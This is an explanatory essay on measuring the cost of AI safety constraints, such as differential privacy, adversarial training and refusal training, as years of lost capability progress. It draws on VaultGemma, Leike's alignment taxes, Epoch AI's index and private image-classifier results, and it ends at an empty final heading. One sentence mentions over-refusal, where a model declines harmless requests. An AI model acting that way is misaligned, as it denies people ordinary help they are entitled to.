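# Measuring the cost of safety constraints in years of lost capability progress

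## What it means to state a safety cost in years

AI developers often limit how they build a model to make it safer or to protect the people whose data went into it. These constraints usually make the model worse at ordinary tasks. Researchers mostly state this loss in points on a test, but some state it in years, as how long ago ordinary models were as good as the constrained model is now.

Google stated a safety cost in years in September 2025, when it released VaultGemma, a language model with a mathematical guarantee of privacy for its training data. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) wrote that private training now yields models about as useful as non-private ones "from roughly 5 years ago".

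The five years are a capability lag, the time between the date an unconstrained model first reached a level of capability and the date a constrained model reached it. Researchers measure the lag from the release date of a matching model, an older unconstrained model with the same scores as the constrained one. For VaultGemma, Google's matching model was OpenAI's GPT-2. Google also named an unconstrained counterpart, a model built as much like VaultGemma as possible but without the constraint. This was Gemma 3 1B, another Google model of the same size. Comparing a constrained model with its counterpart gives the size of the loss today, and comparing it with the matching model expresses that loss in time.

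### Benchmarks, compute and scaling laws

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Once the best models score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives this in its *Epoch Impact Report 2025* as its reason for building the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines at least four benchmark scores per model into a single number.

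Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model. More of it generally gives a better model, and a scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how much better. The technical report on Google's private model, *VaultGemma* (2025), uses a typical form for part of its own law:

loss = E + A / T^α

Here the loss is the model's average error in predicting text, T is the number of training steps, and E, A and α are constants that the researchers fit to their runs. Further training cannot bring the loss below E. Halving the difference between the loss and E takes 2^(1/α) times as many steps. Since progress comes from multiplying the compute, it makes sense to express a setback as a factor too. The compute penalty, k, is the compute a developer spends under a constraint divided by the compute that would give the same capability without it.

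### The main constraints

Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee about a training procedure. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single example, and run the same procedure M on each. For every possible set S of outcomes, the guarantee is that

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 2, the value Google chose, including one example in the training data can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ. This limits what someone can learn about any one example by studying the finished model. In VaultGemma an example is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so the guarantee does not hide a fact that appears in many sequences. The standard training method, DP-SGD, limits how much each example can change the model in an update and then adds random noise. Sinha and McKenna explain that the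 noise makes training less stable and requires much larger batches of examples, and so more compute.

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to give the right answer when an attacker has altered the input to cause an error. SecurityWeek, reporting on a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes confusing lane markings that could make a self-driving car veer off the road. In the laboratory, researchers usually study a narrower problem, in which the attacker may change an image only within a fixed limit. They report clean accuracy, on ordinary images, and robust accuracy, on altered ones. The common defence is adversarial training, which includes altered images in the training data and tends to raise robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the wider debate about safety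 and performance to this trade-off in image classifiers.

Refusal training comes after a language model's main training and teaches it to decline harmful requests. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) names the two usual methods: further training on examples of safe behaviour, and optimising for answers that raters prefer. A common side effect is over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests. Developers can also act earlier by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model has less chance to learn it.

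### Vertical and horizontal gaps

On a chart with date on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, the best unconstrained models form a rising line, and a constrained model is a point below it. One can measure the gap vertically, as the number of capability points lost today, or horizontally, as the time since the best unconstrained models were at the constrained model's level.

Most research measures the cost of safety vertically, as a difference in performance between two models. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the cost as a model's score before safety training minus its score after. *SAVeR²* (2026) does the same for reasoning ability alone. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) examines whether the loss differs between languages. It compares each model's answers to harmless questions with those of a version that had no safety training, so that weaknesses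 the model already had in a language aren't counted as part of the loss. A vertical reading needs only the two models and a test, with no historical data.

Economists used the horizontal reading earlier. Sicherl (1999), in *A New Perspective in Comparative Analysis of Information Society Indicators*, applied it to the number of internet hosts per inhabitant. Finland had 8.8 times as many as Slovenia at the end of 1996 and 8.0 times as many in August 1999, so Slovenia was gaining slightly on that measure. Over the same period, Slovenia's lag behind Finland grew from 2.9 to 4.8 years. Its growth had nearly stopped, and Finland had passed Slovenia's August 1999 level in the second half of 1994. The two readings can therefore move in opposite directions on the same data.

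Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *World Technology Usage Lags*, used the method on ten technologies in 185 countries. For each country they asked how many years earlier the United States had last used the technology as intensively, and they interpolated where the American record had gaps. Uruguay's electricity production per person in 1990 matched the American figure for 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain's lag in personal computers in 2002 was 13 years. Comin et al. prefer lags to levels because lags do not depend on the unit of measurement, which allows electricity to be compared with computers, and because they need a long historical record only for the leading country.

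Both advantages carry over to AI. An image classifier and a language model have no score in common, but each can have a lag, and a single measurement of the constrained model is enough if good records exist for the unconstrained ones. However, the lag also depends on how fast the leading models were improving. As Sicherl noted in 1999, other things equal, the lag shrinks as the growth rate rises. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. For the best non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the rate was 6 points a year. A constraint that lowers a model's score by 7 points therefore sets it back half a year at the faster rate and about 1.2 years at the slower one.

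A second complication is that many models trail the leaders for reasons unrelated to any constraint. Google's Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, scored 142.4 on the ECI in April 2026, a level that OpenAI's o1 had reached in December 2024. The measured lag of a private or robust version would include those fifteen months, even though the constraint didn't cause them. Google dealt with this by comparing VaultGemma with a matching model of similar size. Where no such model exists, one can work out how far the unconstrained counterpart trails the leaders and subtract that from the constrained model's lag.

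### Leike's three taxes

The cost of making an AI system safe is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Alignment Tax*, by markovial, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what people intend, relative to an unaligned alternative. The cost may be developers' time, compute or lost performance. It can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to the loss of all the system's performance.

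Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, split the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned baseline. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, scores fell on some tests of question answering and translation. The developers recovered most of the loss by mixing text like GPT-3's original training data into the later training. This tax can also be negative, since such training sometimes raises scores. A development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes. For InstructGPT, Leike roughly guessed that it was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost, and that most of it didn't depend on the model's size. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to align a newly trained model well enough to release it. This was about nine months for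 GPT-3, but existing code and data had cut it to about three by the time Leike wrote.

Leike was not satisfied with benchmark points as a measure of the performance tax and proposed a unit that converts more directly into money. If the aligned model needs T percent more compute at the time of use to get back to the baseline's performance, the tax is T percent. One way to spend the extra compute is best-of-n, where the model produces n answers and a scoring procedure keeps the best. A model that needs best-of-2 on every task does twice the work, so its tax is 100 percent. If it needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, Leike counts 4 × 10% = 40%. (Strictly the extra is 30 percent, because the developer would have paid for the first of the four answers anyway.)

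This unit and the year serve different purposes. A company can factor a 40 percent tax directly into its prices, and the figure doesn't depend on how fast the rest of the field is progressing. But the tax exists only where more attempts can recover the lost performance. A model that never learned a subject because its developer removed the material may still fail on the hundredth attempt, but one can still look up when ordinary models performed equally badly on it. Leike's T also refers to compute at the time of use, whereas k refers to compute in training, so one cannot simply substitute T for k.

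Leike's third tax is a delay before release, measured in months, and is easy to confuse with a lag. A lag is closer to an equivalent age, meaning how old an unconstrained model of the same ability would be. VaultGemma could have been released the day its training finished and still have performed like a model from five years earlier. A company can also hold a model back for three months of safety work that doesn't reduce its ability. But if models are dated by their release, a three-month delay can add up to three months of lag, because rivals keep improving their models during the wait.

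### Converting compute into years

Converting a compute penalty into a lag in years requires knowing how quickly the leading models improve. Compute alone is a poor measure of that, because improvements in algorithms and data mean the same amount of compute produces better models each year. Researchers therefore use effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better software. Let g, the frontier growth rate, be the factor by which the effective compute of the best unconstrained models grows in a year.

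Suppose those models stand at effective compute C today. A developer who spends C under a constraint with penalty k gets the capability that C/k would buy without it. The frontier was at C/g^L a period of L years ago, so it stood level with the constrained model when g^L = k. Taking logarithms gives the lag:

L = ln k / ln g

As in the ECI example, the lag is the size of the loss divided by the pace of progress, but both are now on a logarithmic scale. The same loss therefore equals more years in periods when progress is slower. For k = 100, the lag is 2.0 years if the frontier grows tenfold a year and 4.2 years if it grows threefold.

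| Compute penalty k | Lag at g = 3 | Lag at g = 10 | Lag at g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 years | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.8 years |

All three values of g have some support. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the growth in hardware, investment and algorithms to get a factor of about 10 a year, which it calls conservative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about 5 for training compute and 2 to 6 for algorithmic efficiency, for a product of 10 to 30. Epoch AI guesses in its essay on software progress that better software alone contributes a factor of 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Multiplying that 10 by the fivefold yearly growth in training compute in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 50.

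The value of 3 fits a frontier that advances through efficiency alone. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates of this kind. In one, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. A rate near 3 is also the better choice when the matching model must have the same training budget as the constrained one, because the comparison then excludes budget growth.

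The formula assumes that g is constant over the whole lag and that k is the same for small and large models, which is often untrue. It can also be rearranged as k = g^L to calculate the compute penalty from the lag, but the result is very sensitive to g. A five-year lag implies a compute penalty of 243 if effective compute grew threefold a year, and of 100,000 if it grew tenfold.

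## The gap between open and closed models: how a lag is measured with care

Some AI companies publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download and run the model. Others keep the weights private and sell access through their own service. The best closed models have usually been ahead of the best open ones, and several groups have measured the gap in months. Researchers have measured this lag more often and more carefully than the lag from any safety constraint.

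Open models do not lag behind closed ones because of a safety constraint. Publishing a model's weights does not make it weaker, and the developers of open models often have far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train its open model Kimi K2.5. OpenAI's closed GPT-5 took eleven times as many, 6.6 × 10²⁵, though Epoch marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. But measuring the progress lost to a safety constraint in years raises the same questions of method, such as how to decide when one model has caught up with another.

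### How Epoch AI builds its index

A lag of several years needs a measure that works for weak and strong models alike, and single benchmarks rarely do. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and so would many better models. The ECI gets round this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score it expects of a model on a benchmark:

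expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, measured by its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope α sets how sharply scores rise around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty well but is of little use for models far above or below it.

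Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together from the scores alone. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if enough other models were tested on both sets of benchmarks to establish how hard each set is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original version, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores in a complete table. It chose the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The current version is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI reports the average with a 90 percent interval. A model gets a score only if at least four of its results lie between 10 and 90 percent, because results near the floor or the ceiling provide little information.

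The method uses no release dates or compute figures. This is a strength when measuring a lag, because assuming that newer models are better would build part of the answer into the index.

The scale is arbitrary, because adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Other scores change when Epoch AI refits the index to new results. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2 in the data published in October 2025 and 147.3 in the May 2026 data. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that change equals nearly three months of lag, so the scores of both models in a comparison should come from the same fit.

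A single number also leaves out what a model is good or bad at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that tests vision. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first topped the index, with 166 points, it also led a version limited to mathematics. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

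### When has one model caught up with another?

The highest ECI score among closed models stays flat until a company releases a better one. An open model's lag is the time since a closed model first reached or passed its score. In October 2025, Epoch AI averaged this lag over every ECI level where it could be measured, using models released since January 2023. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, though Epoch's headline gives it as three months. The gap between the best open and closed scores at a given time averaged 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14.

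The lag varies widely around these averages. Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. By contrast, the open DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 only after about 14 months. It scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, but Epoch AI counts a model as having caught up when the difference is not statistically significant.

In May 2026 Epoch AI measured the lag again with a more elaborate procedure. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open model available and looked for the latest date on which the closed frontier was not significantly ahead of it. It judged significance with the bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the data. Epoch repeatedly drew a new set of benchmark scores at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, and refitted the whole index each time. An open model counted as level with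 a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the refits.

The average lag was four months and the average gap was 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11 points. Epoch gives no such interval for the lag, but reports that it would grow by half, to six months, if near-ties did not count and an open model had to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching up with. Four months lies well inside the earlier interval, so the two results are weak evidence that the gap has widened.

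Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, was released in April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, with 153.5. But their 90 percent intervals, 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi and 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini, mostly overlap. Under the lenient rule, Kimi can therefore count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or even a later model, which shortens its lag.

The lenient rule gives a shorter lag to a model that has taken few tests, because its wide error makes it more likely to come out ahead in 5 percent of the refits. A developer could therefore make a safety constraint appear to cause little lag by giving the constrained model very few tests. The strict rule avoids this problem and also agrees better with the vertical gap, since 8 points at 14 points a year is just under seven months.

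The lag also depends on the day it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and looked for the first day on which a public closed model had matched or beaten each open one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind by December 3, only because 29 days had passed. Epoch AI's daily average includes this ageing, but Raschka's figures at release, such as 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, leave it out. Lag at release is the better measure for a safety constraint, because every model ages after release, with or without a constraint.

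### Why the estimates disagree

The lag depends on the skill that researchers test. On a version of the index limited to cybersecurity, the best open model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts its lag at six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 points, between GPT-5.4, released in March, with 157 and GPT-5.5, released in April, with 162. Barry's range matches those two release dates, so it should not be read as a statistical error range. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the cyber scores rest on only a few tests.

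Lags can differ even within cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives a gap of four to seven months. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each of which tests a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. The higher figure comes from simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on these networks as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

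The same model lags by four months on short tasks and nearly seven on long ones. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has far fewer test networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep to a long plan. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. On Epoch AI's general index, the gap widened slightly over a similar period. The two results are compatible because they come from tests of different things, but either one alone would give the wrong idea of the trend.

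Estimates of the lag also differ depending on whether developers could have seen the test. Questions from a public benchmark can leak into a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to do well on them. A 2026 analysis compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions are mostly secret. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them 4.3 months later, in January 2025. Across about 110 such measurements, open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

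If the private figure is right, public tests miss almost half of the gap. But two problems may make the private figure too high. Private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions from leaking, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores. Some closed developers have also had access to part of the supposedly private material, which would inflate their models' scores. Still, Epoch AI says its own estimate may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones.

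The same problem could affect the lag of a constrained model. If its developer tuned it for a famous benchmark, and the older model it is matched with came out before that benchmark existed, the lag will look shorter than it is.

The third difficulty is that the true frontier is partly hidden. Epoch AI can rate only models with enough public results, and leading companies do not always release their best ones. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The effect is visible when a company announces a model long before releasing it. Epoch AI's data give December 20, 2024 as the publication date of o3 and April 16, 2025 as the release date of the version it tested. An open model that matched o3 would have a lag almost four months longer if measured from the first date, and the average gap is itself four months. Release dates are the only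 dates that outsiders can collect for every model, but they can show only the lag behind the public frontier. The lag behind the leading companies' in-house models is longer by an unknown amount.

### How fast the frontier moves

The length of any lag depends on the pace of the frontier, as the formula L = ln k / ln g shows for compute. Part of that pace comes from algorithms. In 2024, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others estimated that better algorithms had reduced the compute a language model needs by a factor of nearly three a year.

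Ho and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with the new index. They first looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe, so comparing them shows how much capability extra compute adds when the algorithms stay the same. They used that relationship to work out how much of the progress at the frontier compute did not explain, and converted that progress into compute saved. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 a year.

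Estimates of how quickly algorithms reduce the compute needed are very uncertain. The first Llama family gives a factor of 5 a year, the second 4, and Llama 3.1 20. With statistical error, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 figure least but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also had to assume that algorithms reduce compute by the same proportion for small and large models. If a safety constraint multiplies the compute needed by ten, the three estimates would mean a lag of 1.4, 1.7 or 0.8 years, assuming the frontier advanced through algorithms alone. Even if researchers know exactly how much extra compute the constraint requires, a lag calculated from it can hardly be more precise than that.

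The pace of progress is better known when measured directly in capability, and it has increased. Ho and colleagues found a break in the trend around April 2024, after which the best models improved 1.95 times as fast as before. Their test for such breaks is not very reliable, since it falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time in simulated data. But other evidence also suggests an acceleration, including the rise in the ECI's yearly gain from 6 points to 14. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* as higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted.

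METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its central conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the frontier as a whole has doubled its pace to 28 points a year, a gap of 8 points is now a lag of about three and a half months instead of seven.

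METR also publishes a measure that is easier to picture than index points. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Ho and colleagues, earlier work found that this horizon doubled every seven months, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues find that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The time horizon and the index rank models in largely the same order. When Ho and colleagues used index scores to predict the logarithm of the horizon, the scores accounted for 85 percent of the variation.

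The doubling times show how much the meaning of a year has changed:

- at one doubling every 7 months, a year holds 12 / 7 ≈ 1.7 doublings, and the horizon grows by a factor of 2^1.7 ≈ 3.3
- at one doubling every 4 months, a year holds 12 / 4 = 3 doublings, and the horizon grows by a factor of 2^3 = 8

Suppose the best model can handle tasks that take a person 20 hours. At the older rate, a model one year behind it would manage tasks of about six hours, and at the newer rate only two and a half. A constraint that cut a model's horizon to a tenth would set it back by almost two years at the older rate, but about 13 months at the newer one. A one-year lag in 2026 therefore represents a larger gap in capability than a one-year lag in 2022, and one should not compare lags from the two years without converting them first.

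### What a trustworthy lag needs

- **A matched counterpart.** The developer should build or find an unconstrained model with the same size, data and compute. Otherwise the lag also includes differences in budget, as it does between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.
- **Several benchmarks.** Some should be private, and some should test the skills that the constraint is most likely to damage. All the scores should come from the same fit.
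- **A dated frontier.** This is a list of the best unconstrained models with their scores and release dates, and with few long intervals between releases. The researchers should say whether they measured the lag at the constrained model's release or later.
- **An error range in months.** It should come with the rule for near-ties, which on its own moved Epoch AI's estimate from four months to six.

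## Private image classifiers and the comparison with methods from before 2012

The dated frontier is often the hardest of these four requirements to meet, but image classifiers have one. CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cars, birds and ships, and researchers have published accuracy scores on it since 2009. For any private classifier tested on CIFAR-10, one can look up when ordinary classifiers first reached the same accuracy.

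### How DP-SGD trains a model

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Each training example has a gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that shows which small changes would raise the network's error on that example fastest. Ordinary training, known as stochastic gradient descent (SGD), averages the gradients of a small batch of examples, moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction, and repeats. An unusual example can leave a recognisable trace in the finished model. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, set out how DP-SGD prevents this:

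1. Draw a batch of B examples at random from the N in the training set.
2. Compute each example's gradient separately and clip it. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Average the clipped gradients.
4. Add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σC/B, to every entry of the average.
5. Move the parameters a small step against the result.
6. Add the privacy cost of the update to the running total, and stop when the total reaches the budget.

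Steps 2 to 5 amount to one formula, in which w stands for the parameters, η for the step size, gᵢ for the gradient of example i, and ξ for a list of standard normal random numbers:

w ← w − η · [ (1/B) · Σ clip(gᵢ) + (σC/B) · ξ ]

Clipping means that no example can add more than C to the sum, and noise in proportion to C is enough to hide a contribution of that size. Developers leave the sixth step to a privacy accountant, a program that computes an upper limit on ε. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, give a rough version of the calculation for T updates:

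ε ≈ B√T / (σN)

The noise does harm because it is added to every parameter, so its length grows with the square root of the number of parameters. With 551,000 parameters, a batch of 1,000 and σ = 1, the noise has a length of about 0.74C. The average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than C, and it is usually much shorter because gradients from different examples point in different directions. By the formula, a developer who halves σ to reduce the noise can make only a quarter as many updates for the same privacy guarantee. Clipping also does some harm, because shrinking the long gradients but not the short ones changes the direction of the average.

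### Tramèr and Boneh's comparison

Before 2012, most successful image classifiers worked in two stages. Engineers designed features by hand, such as detectors for edges and textures, then trained a simple classifier to tell the classes apart using those features. AlexNet, a deep network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, learned its features directly from the pixels. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes, AlexNet had the right answer among its top five guesses for 84.7 percent of the images, compared with 73.8 percent for the runner-up. Within a few years nearly the whole field had switched to deep networks.

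Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, argued that private learning "has not yet reached its 'AlexNet moment'". On CIFAR-10, the best private network they knew of, by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, reached 66.2 percent test accuracy at ε = 7.53. Tramèr and Boneh went back to handcrafted features, using a ScatterNet, a fixed series of filters whose output changes little when an image shifts or rotates slightly. The filters don't depend on the private images, so they use none of the privacy budget.

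They trained a linear classifier on these features with DP-SGD. It reached 67.0 percent at ε = 3, and a small neural network on the same features reached 69.3 percent. A network trained directly on pixels reached only 59.2 percent at the same ε. At ε = 2.6, the linear classifier matched the 66.2 percent that Papernot reached with an ε 4.9 higher. Because ε is an exponent, that difference makes the limit on how much one example can change the odds of any outcome tighter by a factor of e^4.9, or about 134.

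The handcrafted models did better because good features made the task easy enough to learn in small steps before the privacy budget ran out. Their smaller size, which exposed them to less noise, was not the reason, since the pixel network's accuracy hardly changed when Tramèr and Boneh cut it to about the size of the linear model. They then trained both kinds of model with and without noise, at large and small step sizes. Noise ruined training with large steps but made little difference with small ones, because it averaged out. With small steps, however, the pixel network learned slowly even without noise. Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, later proved something similar for a simplified network. Private training can learn a useful signal, such as the wheel in a picture of a car, only if the signal stands out more from the irrelevant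 background than ordinary training requires.

Tramèr and Boneh's comparison implies that the best private network of 2020 was at least eight years behind, though they did not calculate a lag themselves. They point out that linear classifiers without privacy had already beaten that network's accuracy of 66.2 percent, citing 2012 work by Adam Coates and Andrew Ng.

The true lag is probably closer to ten years, because the 2012 work they cite was not the first to pass 66.2 percent. Krizhevsky had reached 78.9 percent in 2010. The lag could not be much longer, since CIFAR-10 dates only from 2009. The estimate also uses accuracy on one benchmark as the measure of capability, and it depends on ε. At ε = 3, the pixel network would match an even older classifier. The reported ε is also somewhat too low because Tramèr and Boneh, like most researchers in the field, tried many settings on the same private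 images without counting those trials toward the privacy budget.

### More private data, or public data

Tramèr and Boneh also tested how much more data a private network would need to beat handcrafted features. They added up to 500,000 similar web images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set and treated all of them as private. At ε = 3, the pixel network needed about ten times the original amount of data to overtake the ScatterNet models. More data helps so much because, under the rough formula for ε, a training set ten times larger allows a hundred times as many updates at the same ε, batch size and noise. Collecting that much more data may be practical for a company that gathers text from millions of phones, but much less so for a hospital.

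The alternative is to learn the features from public images, which involves no loss of privacy, and to use DP-SGD only to train a linear classifier on top. With features from ImageNet photographs, Tramèr and Boneh reached 92.7 percent accuracy at ε = 2. The same features gave 95 percent without privacy, so the constraint lowered accuracy by only about two points.

Later work varied the public data. Asadian, Weidner and Jiang (2022), in *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Differentially Private Learning*, found that even one public picture, cut up and altered to make many training images, gave features about as good as a ScatterNet's. Tang, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes*, used no photographs at all, only patterns that a computer had generated at random. At ε = 2, accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranges widely with the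 choice:

| Public data | Accuracy at ε = 2 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| None (ScatterNet features) | 67.2% | Tramèr and Boneh |
| Computer-generated patterns | 77.3% | Tang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 other classes | 80.0% | Tramèr and Boneh |
| ImageNet without its labels | 94.9% | Asadian and colleagues |
| ImageNet with its labels | 95.4% | De and colleagues |
| JFT, Google's in-house collection of web images | 98.8% | Tang and colleagues, from earlier work |

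Ordinary classifiers passed 67.2 percent accuracy in 2010. They passed 98.8 percent between 2016, when Wide-ResNet scored a little over 95 percent, and 2020, when another network reached 99.5 percent. The choice of public data therefore moves the matching date by at least six years at the same privacy budget.

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) object to making progress through public pretraining in their position paper *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), who include Tramèr and Kamath, summarise the objection in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both consist mostly of everyday objects, so training on one prepares a model well for the other. Medical images look quite different, and there may be few public images like them. Success on CIFAR-10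 may then be weak evidence of how well a method works on the data that most needs protection. The privacy guarantee also covers only the private images, so it doesn't protect people who appear in the public ones.

Berrada and colleagues offer a reply to the point about medical images. They found that training on photographs of everyday objects prepared a network well for X-rays. They trained the network on 14 million ImageNet photographs, then used DP-SGD to adapt it to CheXpert, a set of 224,000 chest X-rays. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random image with a condition above a random image without it. Guessing gives 50 percent. The private model scored 89.2 percent at ε = 8, compared with 90.0 percent for the same model without privacy and 93.0 percent for the best published system.

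Mokhtari and colleagues found that ImageNet photographs also helped a great deal on EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs. At ε = 8, their best private models scored 67.4 percent without public data and 80.8 percent with ImageNet. The ImageNet model's unconstrained counterpart scored 83.6 percent, and the best published system had reached 95.1 percent, so most of the gap to that system is unrelated to privacy and should not count towards the lag. They also tested a large model that had learned from billions of web images. It had never seen the training images of CIFAR-10 or EyePACS, which makes it perfectly private (ε = 0). It scored almost perfectly on CIFAR-10, where its lag would be close to zero, but only 50.7 percent on EyePACS, which is no better than guessing.

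The value of public data thus depends on how well it suits the private task, even within a single field. In *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026) chose the mix of public X-rays to fit the disease in question and raised AUC by up to 3.7 points over an even mix. A lag for a private model that uses public data therefore means little unless the developer names that data. Mokhtari and colleagues recommend reporting results with no public data as the "purest" measure of progress, and the record of such results on CIFAR-10 is long enough to show a trend.

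### The lag from 2020 to 2026

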